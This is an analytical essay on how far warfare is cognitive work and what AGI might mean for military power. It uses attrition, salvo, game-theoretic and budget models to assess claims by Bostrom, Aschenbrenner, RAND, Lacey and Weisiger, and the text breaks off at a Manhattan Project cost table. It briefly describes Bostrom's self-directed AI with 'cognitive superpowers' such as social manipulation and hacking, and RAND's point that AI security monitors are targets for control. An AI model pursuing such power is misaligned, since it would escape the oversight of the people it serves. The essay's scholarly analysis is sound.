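# How far military capability is cognitive work, and what this implies for AI in warfare

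## The claim that war is mostly cognitive work

Military capability is what an armed force can do against a given opponent, such as holding a line, sinking a fleet or shooting down incoming missiles. It depends on soldiers, machines, fuel and explosives, and also on cognitive work, meaning work that produces information or a decision, such as a design, an analysis, a plan or an order. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) as able to do anything a person can do today with a laptop and an internet connection. That description also serves as a rough test of which work counts as cognitive.

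Over the past decade or so, several writers have argued that very capable AI would bring overwhelming military power, because most of what wins wars is cognitive work. They include a philosopher, a former OpenAI researcher and, more recently, people who teach or advise the US armed forces. It matters whether they are right, because a government that believes them has a reason to race for AGI, and perhaps a reason to attack a rival that seems about to build it first.

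These writers start from different places and stress different things, but a fair reconstruction of the argument they share would run as follows:

1. What a force can do depends mainly on the design of its weapons, the way it organises its people, and its strategy.
2. Designing weapons, organising forces and choosing strategy are each mostly cognitive work.
3. AI will do cognitive work better than people do, faster, and in much greater quantity.
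4. Therefore whoever has the most capable AI will gain a large military advantage, perhaps a decisive one, meaning that no opponent could stop them from getting their way by force.

Premise 3 combines advantages that need not arrive together: a better plan, the same plan an hour earlier, and a million extra engineers working in parallel. The conclusion is also comparative. If both sides have equally good AI, it is not obvious that either gains anything over the other, so the argument needs a gap between them that lasts long enough to use. But the argument depends most on the word "mostly" in premise 2, which can mean at least four things.

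### A drone brigade

A fictional brigade of 2,000 people can serve as an example. It fights with small explosive drones, which pilots steer through video goggles. Its staffing and budget are also invented.

Designing an armed drone involves choosing the airframe, motor, battery and warhead, and designing the radio link and the software that keeps the drone on course when the enemy jams that link. An engineer does nearly all of this at a desk. But to find out whether the design works, someone has to fly prototypes into nets and jammers and set off warheads on a test range.

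Organisation covers who is in a crew, how the crew asks for more batteries, how long a pilot trains, and which officer may authorise a strike without asking a superior. It includes force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons. Writing the training syllabus is plainly cognitive work. So is most of the teaching, although pilots learn much of their skill by practice and could not write all of it down.

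As for strategy, the brigade's commander and staff decide which road to watch, whether to spend drones on trucks or on guns, and when to save them for an attack. People far above the brigade decide whether the road is worth fighting for.

That leaves much activity that does not look like thinking. Factory workers wind motors and solder boards. Drivers bring crates forward, armourers attach the charges, and crews dig shelters and carry batteries through mud at night. Supply also involves cognitive work, such as purchasing and route planning, but people still have to move the supplies.

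Flying a drone is harder to classify because the pilot works the controls by hand. But the controller sends out steering commands, which are information, so flying counts as cognitive work by the definition above. Software can already take over the last stretch of the flight. A drone brigade is therefore a much more favorable example for the claim than an infantry company that has to clear a row of cellars.

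### Four meanings of "mostly cognitive"

Suppose the brigade costs $100 million a year. It spends $70 million on drones, explosives, vehicles and fuel, $25 million on pay, and $5 million on design and software contracts. Of its 2,000 people, 1,200 do cognitive work as pilots, planners, analysts, programmers and instructors. The other 800 drive, assemble, arm, carry, repair and guard. Everyone earns the same.

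*Cost share* is the part of spending that goes to cognitive work. The brigade spends $15 million on the pay of its cognitive workers and $5 million on design, so its cost share is 20%. *Labour share* is the part of working time that goes to cognitive work, and for the brigade's own staff it is 60%. The brigade's work is therefore mostly cognitive by labour share but mostly physical by cost share. Both figures also depend on what is counted. Counting the factory workers who built the drones would lower the labour share, while counting the design cost included in the price of each drone would raise the cost share.

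*Explained variation* is how much of the difference between victory and defeat, across many cases, a factor accounts for statistically. To keep the arithmetic short, let hits stand in for victory. A brigade's monthly hits are

H = N × p,

where N is the number of drones it launches and p is the share that hit. Treat p as the product of cognitive work, ignoring weather and bad batteries. Now compare forty such brigades. If each of them receives 5,000 drones a month, every difference in H comes from p, and a statistician will find that cognitive work explains everything. If the crews are all equally good and deliveries range from 1,000 to 10,000, cognitive work explains nothing, although no brigade could hit anything without it. The result depends on what happened to vary among the cases, which is a different matter from what is important within any one of them.

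*Marginal return* is how much capability rises when cognitive work improves and everything else stays the same. For the brigade it is

ΔH = N × Δp.

Reported drone hit rates illustrate this. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, told the journalist Jordan Schneider in *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that, according to Ukrainian drone operators, an average pilot hits the target with perhaps 15–20% of drones and a highly trained pilot in an elite unit with 70–75%. For systems in which AI steers the final stretch, he put the hit rate above 80% after about 30 minutes of training. These figures come from a journalist's conversations, not a trial, and a hit does not always kill or destroy the target.

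If these figures are taken at face value, a brigade of average pilots that launches 5,000 drones a month with a 20% hit rate scores 1,000 hits. AI guidance that raises the rate to 80% would give it 4,000 hits from the same number of drones. An elite brigade that already hits 75% of the time scores 3,750, so the same software would add only 250 hits, or just under 7%. Flawless guidance would raise either brigade's total from 4,000 to 5,000, another 25%, and any further gain would require more drones. If deliveries fell to 500 drones a month, raising the hit rate from 20% to 80% would add 300 hits instead of 3,000.

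Guidance software and drones are complements, meaning that each is needed alongside the other and is worth more when there is more of the other. The software can also substitute for much of pilot training. Which relation dominates will vary from one part of a force to another.

Of the four meanings, only marginal return directly predicts what AI would add, because AI first changes the quality and quantity of cognitive work. The other three are at best clues. In the example, an input with a 20% cost share quadrupled the output of one brigade and barely changed that of another. Economists can link cost share to marginal return for a firm that buys its inputs in the cheapest workable mix and has constant returns to scale. An input's cost share then equals the percentage rise in output from one percent more of that input. But armies seldom buy their inputs this way, and the AI argument concerns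 changes much larger than one percent.

### How its proponents put it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on "cognitive superpowers". Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance over other animals to a slightly expanded set of mental faculties, and he infers that a much more intelligent system could be extremely powerful. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online reading group on the book, lists the superpowers as intelligence amplification (an AI's skill at improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Military force appears in this list as something that technology research can create. Bostrom's definition is comparative, since a system has a superpower only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of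 civilisation. He has in mind an AI that acts for itself, whereas later writers mostly think of states that own one.

His premise is a claim about the marginal returns to intelligence, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked it on those grounds in a review that the same post quotes. Davis pointed out that the much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared had brought no comparable growth in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to humans as an elephant is to a mouse. Power evidently rose steeply with intelligence at one stage, but that does not show how much further increases in intelligence would add.

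In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his main example of what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared defences, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights. He argues that superintelligent researchers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI might be worth as much as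 the coalition's lead was. He thinks the advantage could even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they launch.

The coalition's lead lay in weapons that factories had already built and crews had already learned to use. To get from AI-made designs to a fielded force, Aschenbrenner adds a step in which AI solves robotics, robot factories multiply, and the leader outproduces its rivals in interceptors and drones as well as outthinking them. This step goes beyond marginal return as defined above, because it no longer holds everything else fixed. He allows that unknown limits of science and "many frictions" could slow progress, but holds that a decisive advantage would not need godlike advances. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach (2026) judged that by May 2026 events had substantially supported the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure, but that the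 political reordering it proposed had mostly not happened.

RAND, the American policy research organisation, treats the matter as a contingency to plan for. Jim Mitre's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), condenses a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. He asked the senators to imagine an AI company whose new model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. The first problem he lists is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". His example is a system so good at finding holes in enemy networks that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to retaliate in kind. This is probably the clearest example of war as cognitive work, because the weapon is itself information and doesn't have to be manufactured before it can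 be used.

By contrast, the next problem on Mitre's list is that AGI might shift the balance between hiding and finding, or between precision and mass, in favour of whichever state reorganised best. The history of military innovation suggests to him that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden, told Schneider much the same. He worries that American companies will lead in breakthroughs while the government lags in using them. Premise 2 counts organisation as cognitive work for AI to improve, but on this view organisation also determines how much an army gains from AI.

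In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, takes the claim as far as anyone has. He expects AI to control military operations entirely after 2030, at least in the decisive early engagements, and sees AI-assisted targeting in the recent campaign against Iran as a modest preview. He argues that a force will lose if it keeps humans "in the loop", approving each strike, or even "on the loop", supervising and ready to step in, because a faster enemy will destroy it while it waits for a human decision.

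Lacey describes thousands of swarms of thousands of drones each. Some drones are sent only to be destroyed and report what destroyed them, and assault swarms follow with that information. If a swarm of 10,000 with ten targets loses 1,000 drones on the first, software agents reassign some of the remaining 9,000 before any officer could read the report. Human judgement goes into the "commander's intent", a statement of aims and limits that he expects to run to tens of thousands of pages. People write this last order before the war, and the machines follow it throughout.

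Lacey stresses speed, whereas Bostrom and Aschenbrenner stress the quality and quantity of thinking. He imagines a war in which both sides have AGI, so the side whose AI improves faster during the fighting wins. He largely takes the hardware for granted because he believes American industry could already make hundreds of millions of drones once it geared up for war.

Lacey nonetheless concedes that the loser of the machine battle may refuse to accept defeat, and that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins. In either case, the fighting would return to the ground. He quotes the historian T. R. Fehrenbach, who wrote that one can bomb a land forever, but to hold and protect it one must send soldiers into the mud. Lacey adds that AGI systems may collapse when they encounter something absent from their training data. He concludes that the United States still needs a well-trained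 conventional force, so his thesis applies more to the opening phase of a war than to the whole of it.

### Limits, friction and the political aim

Critics point to physical, political and moral limits. The physical limits are the stocks, factories, distances and fortifications that constrain any plan. Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no amount of intelligence is enough to overcome a well-prepared defence. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, adds that nobody could test a disarming strike on a nuclear power in the real world before launching it, and that the defender can use decoys. The political limits concern what force can obtain from people who keep resisting, or from a government that still has nuclear weapons. The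 moral limits concern which tasks a state may hand to a machine, even one that does them well. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* describes a vision, gaining ground among defence planners, in which human involvement becomes marginal. A moral objection to that vision could hold even if every premise about capability were true.

Part of the physical difficulty of war is what the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the accidents, errors, fear and fatigue that separate real war from war on paper. Because of friction, he wrote in *On War*, "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." At the end of Book One (in the Clausewitz Studies text), he groups danger, bodily exertion, information and friction as a "general friction", a resistant medium through which every activity in war must move. The military historian Martin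 van Creveld holds that friction gets worse as the number of people involved rises. His example is Marshal Grouchy, whose corps spent the day of Waterloo marching to and fro after Napoleon's communications with him failed.

In the drone brigade, friction means batteries that freeze overnight, drivers who take the wrong track, and pilots who fly into trees because they have not slept. This friction counts both for and against the claim. AI does not tire or panic, as Lacey stresses, and van Creveld's multiplier has less effect in a force with fewer people. But AI does not stop batteries from freezing, and software may also fail in ways that no army has yet learned to expect.

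Capability also differs from political success, which means achieving what the war was for. The brigade might destroy every vehicle on its stretch of road and help to take the town beyond, but the enemy government might still refuse to sign anything, or the townspeople might refuse to obey the new administration. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a translated article from the Chinese army's newspaper, argues that new technology keeps changing how war is fought but has not changed its coercive purpose. Coercion works only if the other side gives in. Weisiger notes that a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. Aschenbrenner's casualty figures from 1991 and the brigade's count of hits both measure capability, not political success.

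## Formal models of what better reasoning can change

The marginal return to cognition in war is hard to observe directly, because nobody can fight the same war again with better staff work. Formal models offer an easier test, though they can't supply the true numbers. They show how far the case for AI's military power depends on assumptions that its proponents seldom state, such as how easily thinking can replace material or how predictable the enemy is.

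### Bottlenecks

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. The arithmetic behind his point, Amdahl's law, applies to any job that consists of successive steps. If cognitive work takes up a share c of the total time, and AI does that work k times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/k).

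If thinking becomes 100 times faster (k = 100), a job that is half cognitive by time (c = 0.5) goes about twice as fast, and one that is nine-tenths cognitive (c = 0.9) goes about nine times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would raise these figures only to 2 and 10, because the physical steps still take as long as before.

Suppose the drone brigade's kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, takes 20 minutes. Identifying the truck, reporting it and getting permission to strike take 12 minutes, and the flight takes the other 8. AI that does the first 12 minutes of work 100 times faster cuts them to about 7 seconds. The whole sequence still takes just over 8 minutes, so a truck that stops for only five minutes gets away.

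The commander might respond by keeping drones in the air above the road, so that the flight takes one minute instead of eight. That uses up more batteries and more drones, but it gets much more out of the fast analysis. Amdahl's law leaves out this kind of adjustment because it takes the steps as given. To include it, economists use a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. Let C stand for cognitive work and P for everything physical, set both to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight:

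Y = (½C^r + ½P^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(C × P). Now raise cognition 100-fold and leave the physical input alone:

| Elasticity σ | Output after a 100-fold rise in C | Ceiling if C rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | about 2 | 2 |
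| 1 | 10 | none |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | about 50 | none |

The first row matches Amdahl's result for c = 0.5 because the two formulas are identical at that elasticity. In every row, cognition starts with a share of one half, and a 1% increase in it raises output by about 0.5%. But a 100-fold increase multiplies output by anywhere from 2 to 50, depending on the elasticity, so the share alone doesn't determine the effect of a large increase.

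The elasticity probably varies a lot between activities and with the time available. A gun crew that has run out of shells can't make up for the shortage by thinking, but over ten years engineers might design a guided shell that does the work of fifty ordinary ones. So the argument for AI looks stronger for long research programmes than for a battle already under way.

Aschenbrenner's robot factories would raise P as well as C. If both rise 100-fold, output rises 100-fold at any elasticity. His argument therefore depends less on whether intelligence can replace material than on how quickly AI could produce the material.

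### Attrition

A production function does not represent an enemy. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote a pair of equations for two forces that shoot at each other. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a US Army War College article, describes the change he wanted to capture. A force twice as large was twice as powerful before machine guns and modern artillery, but four times as powerful afterwards.

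Let A and B be the numbers of aircraft that each side still has. Each of side A's aircraft shoots down a enemy aircraft per hour, and each of side B's shoots down b. The losses are then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes both right-hand sides −abAB, so aA × dA/dt equals bB × dB/dt. Therefore aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight, and the side with the larger starting value, aA² or bB², wins. This is Lanchester's square law. A side's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to its lethality, because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

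*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January 2026 RAND study by Burdette and colleagues, applies the square law to AI. In its example, as recounted in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, one side has 300 advanced autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft, and the other has 950 cheaper, simpler drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones' is 950² = 902,500. The drones win, with √(902,500 − 810,000), or about 304, still flying.

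If each fighter were eleven times as lethal instead of nine, the fighters would win and have about 89 left. RAND's analysts took the nine from 1945, when the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. They suggest that this is probably about as large a gap in quality as any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. People who expect superintelligence will not accept this ceiling, since they think AI could design weapons that outclass anything in history. But even with such weapons, quality is a hard way to make up for numbers, because under the square law a force has to be more than 100 times as lethal to beat ten times as many aircraft.

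ScienceBlog adds that the cheaper swarm wins "every time", which is true only because the equations leave out chance. It also says that each advanced fighter kills nine enemies for each fighter lost. If that ratio held throughout the battle, the fighters would win. Lanchester's linear law gives a fixed exchange ratio, and it applies when aircraft meet in separate duels, or when guns fire blindly into an area and more targets there mean more hits. Strength under this law is lethality times number, which gives the fighters 2,700 and the drones 950. The fighters would shoot down all 950 drones and lose only about 106 of their own.

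Which law is more accurate depends partly on tactics. The drones do best when they can all fire at once, while the fighters do best by picking off isolated drones and leaving. Good force employment may therefore help determine whether a side's strength grows in proportion to its numbers or to their square, which would give cognition a larger role than the lethality coefficient alone suggests.

Neither law has a good record against real battles. In 1954 J. H. Engel showed that the square law could closely reproduce the daily strength of American troops on Iwo Jima, but he had no daily figures for the Japanese, which made a good fit easier to get. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) tested the laws on detailed daily data from Kursk and the Ardennes. They found that neither the square nor the linear law fitted well or did consistently better than the other, and that no version with constant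 kill rates fitted very well. The 304 survivors are therefore an illustration of the trade-off between numbers and quality under one set of assumptions, not a forecast.

Missile combat needs a different model, because missiles arrive in bursts and the target can shoot some of them down. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes wrote salvo equations for this case. In their simplest form, a fleet's losses equal the number of missiles that get past its defences, divided by the number of hits needed to disable a ship. Suppose ten ships each face four incoming missiles and can each stop three. Ten missiles get through, and if two hits disable a ship, the fleet loses five ships. Better software that lets each ship stop four missiles would cut the losses to zero. If the attacker then doubles the salvo, forty missiles get through and the fleet loses all ten ships. A modest improvement in cognition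 therefore makes a large difference when the number of missiles the fleet can stop is close to the number arriving, and very little otherwise.

AI also makes it cheaper to field weapons in large numbers. Horowitz coined the term "precise mass" for cheap one-way drones that strike with an accuracy only expensive cruise missiles once had. According to ScienceBlog, RAND's analysts estimate that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. The robotic fighter has no cockpit, ejection seat or life support. No pilot has to train on it, so an air force can store it for years like a missile and test it only occasionally.

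Under the square law, a side that relies on numbers must field just over three times as many aircraft to overcome a ninefold disadvantage in lethality. If its aircraft cost half as much as the enemy's, it spends about one and a half times as much in total. If the enemy's cost 4.7 times as much, 950 of the cheaper aircraft cost the same as about 202 of the expensive ones, so the larger force is also the cheaper one. This calculation has two weaknesses. Removing the pilot would make the advanced fighter cheaper too, and nobody has shown that a Valkyrie-like drone would really be one-ninth as lethal as its opponent. Still, the calculation makes the argument for AI less dependent on exceptional skill in combat, because a moderately capable autopilot could add more to a force than a superb one if it lets the force afford three times as many aircraft.

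### Opponents who also think

Lanchester's forces shoot at each other but never choose anything. A two-route game puts the choices back. An attacker can advance along a northern or a southern road, and the defender has one mobile reserve to place on either. The northern road is the better one. The table gives the attacker's chance of breaking through:

| | Reserve in the north | Reserve in the south |
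|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 20% | 80% |
| Attack in the south | 60% | 0% |

If the defender always guards the north, the attacker goes south and succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose instead that the defender rolls a die and guards the north two times in three. An attack in the north then succeeds with probability ⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 80% = 40%, and an attack in the south with probability ⅔ × 60% + ⅓ × 0% = 40%. Since both roads offer the same chance, a perfect reasoner does no better than someone who always attacks in the north. Game theorists call the defender's deliberate randomising a mixed strategy.

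Weisiger builds the first half of his case on this result. He distinguishes two ways AGI might outperform people, by making smarter decisions and by making faster ones. He argues that war is so competitive that adversaries learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence will be defeated a significant part of the time and will suffer losses even when it wins. He adds that an AGI new to the battlefield may have blind spots, as current AI does, and that an enemy would look for them.

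A good objection to this is that real commanders don't choose at random, because they have habits, doctrines and superiors to satisfy. If the defender in the example guards the north 80% of the time instead of two-thirds, an attacker who has noticed can go south and succeed 48% of the time. The right mixture is also easy to find with two roads but practically impossible to find with thousands of options. In 2017 Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, mainly by coming closer to the ideal mixture than they could. But unlike war, poker has fixed rules and allows endless practice.

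The cap also disappears if the attacker can find out where the reserve is. An attacker who always knows this can attack wherever the reserve isn't, and will succeed about 67% of the time (⅔ × 60% + ⅓ × 80%). In this example, good reconnaissance raises the chance of success by 27 percentage points, and spotting the defender's habit raises it by 8. The cap also doesn't limit an attacker who can change the table, with a better weapon or a third road that the defender believes is impassable.

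Weisiger's main historical case is the German conquest of France in 1940, and it supports both sides. The German army deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, and took an enormous risk in doing so. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and shifted forces from the Low Countries towards the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger writes that an AGI might have identified the best available gamble, but that the plan would still have been a gamble. That seems right but incomplete. The gamble succeeded because the Allied commanders did roughly what the German planners expected, and a better reasoner would presumably predict its opponents better.

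His point about prepared defences holds even if neither side randomises. Where firepower is overwhelming, troops massed at one point are likely to be destroyed. Defenders disperse, take cover, combine different weapons and give up ground to gain time. An AGI that could simulate all of this accurately might find the way through with the fewest losses, but he thinks those losses would still be substantial. In the two-route game, this corresponds to a table in which every entry is low.

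Weisiger argues that enemy adaptation and the need for resupply would limit the advantage of faster decisions. He accepts that drone swarms acting at superhuman speed could overwhelm local defences, and that constant surveillance might make the battlefield transparent. But every successful innovation becomes the enemy's main target, just as drones in Ukraine have been countered with both jammers and simple nets. Because no system would survive for long under such attack, a force built around AGI would need constant replacements. Factory output would then be the slow step that, as in Amdahl's law, limits what the force could gain from speed.

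He expects the gap to widen between armies that use AI well and armies that don't. Against an advanced army without AGI, he expects real but smaller gains, partly because much of the benefit of machine speed comes well before AGI. He also expects well-supplied defences that use AI to become even harder to break. He therefore concludes that the first country to get AGI would gain less than many people fear, and that rivals have correspondingly less reason to race or to strike first. He doesn't estimate how much less the country would gain. Lacey, who expects the faster machine to win the opening battles, could accept most of these constraints and still think the war would be over before resupply mattered.

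Better reasoning can also change how finely a commander divides a force. In the Colonel Blotto game, two commanders distribute their troops over several battlefields, and whoever has more troops on a battlefield wins it. Suppose there are three battlefields and each side has six units, but one side can move its units only in blocks of three. It can place them 3-3-0 or 6-0-0. The flexible side places its units 4-1-1 and chooses at random which battlefield gets the four. It always wins two battlefields against 6-0-0. It also wins two against 3-3-0, unless its four units land on the empty battlefield, which happens one time in three.

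Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021), in *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*, studied larger versions of the game. They compared a "mosaic" force, made of many small units, with a "monolithic" one that allocates its strength in larger units. The mosaic force could exploit its opponent's coarser allocation, but this advantage faded as the forces grew. It persisted at every size when the units had several different capabilities whose effects varied between battlefields. This is one of the clearer cases in which organisation alone, with the same total force, changes who wins, and AI might make it practical to coordinate many small units. The researchers call for more realistic games, with limited munitions and payoffs drawn from real kill chains.

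### Hiding, command and cyber

Burdette and colleagues examine four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They present their study as a framework and a preliminary assessment, and conclude that the United States should use AI to exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience.

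RAND researchers think the hider can keep up with the finder, even though AI can combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than any human analyst. According to ScienceBlog, they propose "fog of war machines", software that plans deception as other software plans attacks. It would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic, move troops while no satellite is overhead, and occasionally reveal a real unit if that adds to the confusion. Edward Geist, one of the researchers, had proposed the idea with Marjory Blumenthal in War on the Rocks in 2019.

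Part of their reasoning is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case exactly without the work growing explosively as the problem gets larger. If three sensors each detect the same ten objects, an analyst working out which reports belong to the same object has (10!)², or about 13 trillion, possible matchings to consider. If the hider adds ten decoys, the number rises to about 6 × 10³⁶, and a computer 100 times faster makes hardly any difference.

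This argument is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness only rules out a guarantee of the exact answer in the worst case, and tracking software routinely finds good approximate answers. Planning the best possible deception is usually a hard problem of the same kind, so the hider's software would also have to approximate.

The limit on information is more convincing. ScienceBlog reports the researchers' point that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have. Suppose that ten missile launchers stand among 90 decoys that look identical to every available sensor. Any reasoner must give each object a 10% chance of being real, and 50 missiles will destroy five launchers on average. If a new heat sensor picks out 90% of the launchers and 20% of the decoys, it flags nine launchers and 18 decoys, so 27 missiles are enough to destroy nine launchers. That improvement comes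 from the new sensor, but a better reasoner would also help if it noticed in the existing data that fuel trucks visit only the real launchers. In practice, it will often be hard to say in advance how much useful information remains unnoticed in the data.

RAND's researchers expect mission command, in which superiors set the aim and subordinates decide how to reach it, to survive AI. They don't expect one system at headquarters to direct everything or autonomous swarms to decide everything for themselves, though AI could plausibly push armies in either direction. According to ScienceBlog, their reason is that command is limited mainly by information rather than brainpower. For example, a drone crew may know that the track to the bridge has flooded, while headquarters knows that the neighbouring brigade will withdraw at noon. AI helps both make better use of what they know, but each still lacks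 the other's information.

AI could also pass the information along. There would be much less reason to let subordinates decide if every crew's video and every order reached everyone within a second, in a usable form. Jamming, limited bandwidth and the difficulty of knowing which detail will matter all make this harder, and their importance will vary from war to war. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, treat unequal information as a defining strength of mission command instead of a defect. In their scheme, AI condenses both the reports going up from the field and the guidance going down to the front. They propose a way to organise the flow but don't test whether armies would fight better with it.

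In cyber conflict, the attacker currently has an advantage because it needs only one way in, while the defender has to protect everything. Suppose a network has 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding any given one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. RAND's researchers think the defender's best hope is AI that writes better code. If it removes 90 of the flaws before anyone installs the software, the attacker's chance falls to about 40%. But if the attacker's own AI raises the chance of finding each flaw from 5% to 20%, the attacker's overall chance goes back up to 89%.

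The result depends on which side improves faster and on how long old software stays in use. RAND's researchers expect AI to make military networks more resilient in the long term, but they think attackers will always be able to penetrate some networks, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. They also warn that defensive AI gives attackers a new target, since whoever controls an AI security monitor may control the whole network. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the literature but does not predict which side AI will favour. Neither view rules out Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike", which would have to come before the defenders had repaired their systems.

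Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to far outperform people in cyber conflict, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. He notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full capabilities. He adds that AGI would have no reliable way past an air gap, the physical separation of a critical system from outside networks. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, crossed an air gap, but probably needed someone to carry it in on a USB drive.

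## Budgets, jobs and weapon programmes: how much of arming is design

In a formal model, the modeller chooses the share of cognitive work. Budgets, staffing figures and the histories of weapon programmes give a rough idea of the real share, at least for the United States, which publishes a great deal about all three. They mainly show cognitive work's share of cost and labour, and are only indirect evidence of its marginal return.

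### The US defence budget

The Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025, has asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. The dollar figures below come from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The last column is only a guess at the share of each account that pays for work a person could do on a laptop.

| Account | 2025, actual | 2027, requested | Guess at the cognitive part |
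|---|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | $142bn (16%) | $344bn (24%) | 50–90% |
| Procurement | $174bn (20%) | $413bn (28%) | 10–30% |
| Operation and maintenance | $339bn (39%) | $431bn (30%) | 20–50% |
| Military personnel | $186bn (22%) | $205bn (14%) | 30–60% |
| Construction, housing and other funds | $21bn (2%) | $58bn (4%) | left out |

The cost share for 2025 is 25% using the low guesses and 53% using the high ones. The 2027 request gives the same results, although the research account grows from 16% of the total to 24%. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the mix of spending within each account. Procurement pays for the engineers who keep a missile line running as well as for the missiles. Operation and maintenance covers fuel and spare parts, but also civilian analysts, headquarters staff and much of the training.

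Much of the research account buys hardware, even though it looks like the most cognitive part of the budget. According to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), basic and applied research would get $8.2 billion in 2027, or 2.4% of the account. Another $104 billion would go to advanced components and prototypes, $48 billion to developing complete systems, and $133 billion to what the budget calls operational system development, which mostly means upgrading weapons already in service. Classified programmes, which are spread across these categories, would take $59 billion.

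Testing is also hard to classify. A test flight produces only information, so it counts as cognitive work under the definition used so far, but it can't be done on a computer alone. The guesses in the table exclude such work, which is why the lower guess for research is only 50%. Computing is hard to classify too, because the request includes $46 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of large-scale computing infrastructure, which is physical but also produces information. As AI takes over cognitive work, more of the spending on that work will go to chips, buildings and electricity.

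The 2027 column is also only a request. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $350 billion of it as mandatory funding, which Congress would have to pass in a separate bill. As of August, according to the Service, Congress had not passed the ordinary defence appropriations either. A slide in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* puts research and procurement together at 43% of the budget in 1984, 40% in 2024 and 52% in the new request. Because this share can move by 12 points in three years, it reflects a government's priorities more than what war requires.

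### Who does the work

The same request provides for 1,342,900 active troops. It is harder to establish how much of their working time is cognitive than how the money divides. The best-known estimates of each job's exposure to AI rely on O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. O*NET lists specifically military occupations, such as infantry, but has no task data for them.

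Officers make up a little under a fifth of the active force, and most of them plan, supervise or fly, so that is a reasonable floor for the cognitive share of military labour. Enlisted intelligence analysts, signallers, clerks and air traffic controllers raise the figure. How far it rises depends largely on how one counts mechanics and technicians. A helicopter mechanic may spend an hour working out why a warning light has come on and ten minutes replacing the sensor, or the other way round.

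The services also differ so much that an average across them means little. The Space Force, whose members mostly operate satellites and radars from consoles, would have 13,200 people in 2027. That is 1% of active troops, but the service would get 12% of the research account, or about $3.1 million per member. The Army would have 469,000 soldiers and about $40,000 of research money for each. AI could in principle do most of the Space Force's console work, but that would replace only a very small share of all troops. These figures leave out civilian employees and contractors, who do most of the designing.

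### The Manhattan Project

Popular histories of the atomic bomb tend to treat it as a triumph of theoretical physics. The accounts look different. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, part of the research behind Stephen Schwartz's book *Atomic Audit*, breaks down the spending up to the end of 1945, using figures from an official history:

| Site or purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
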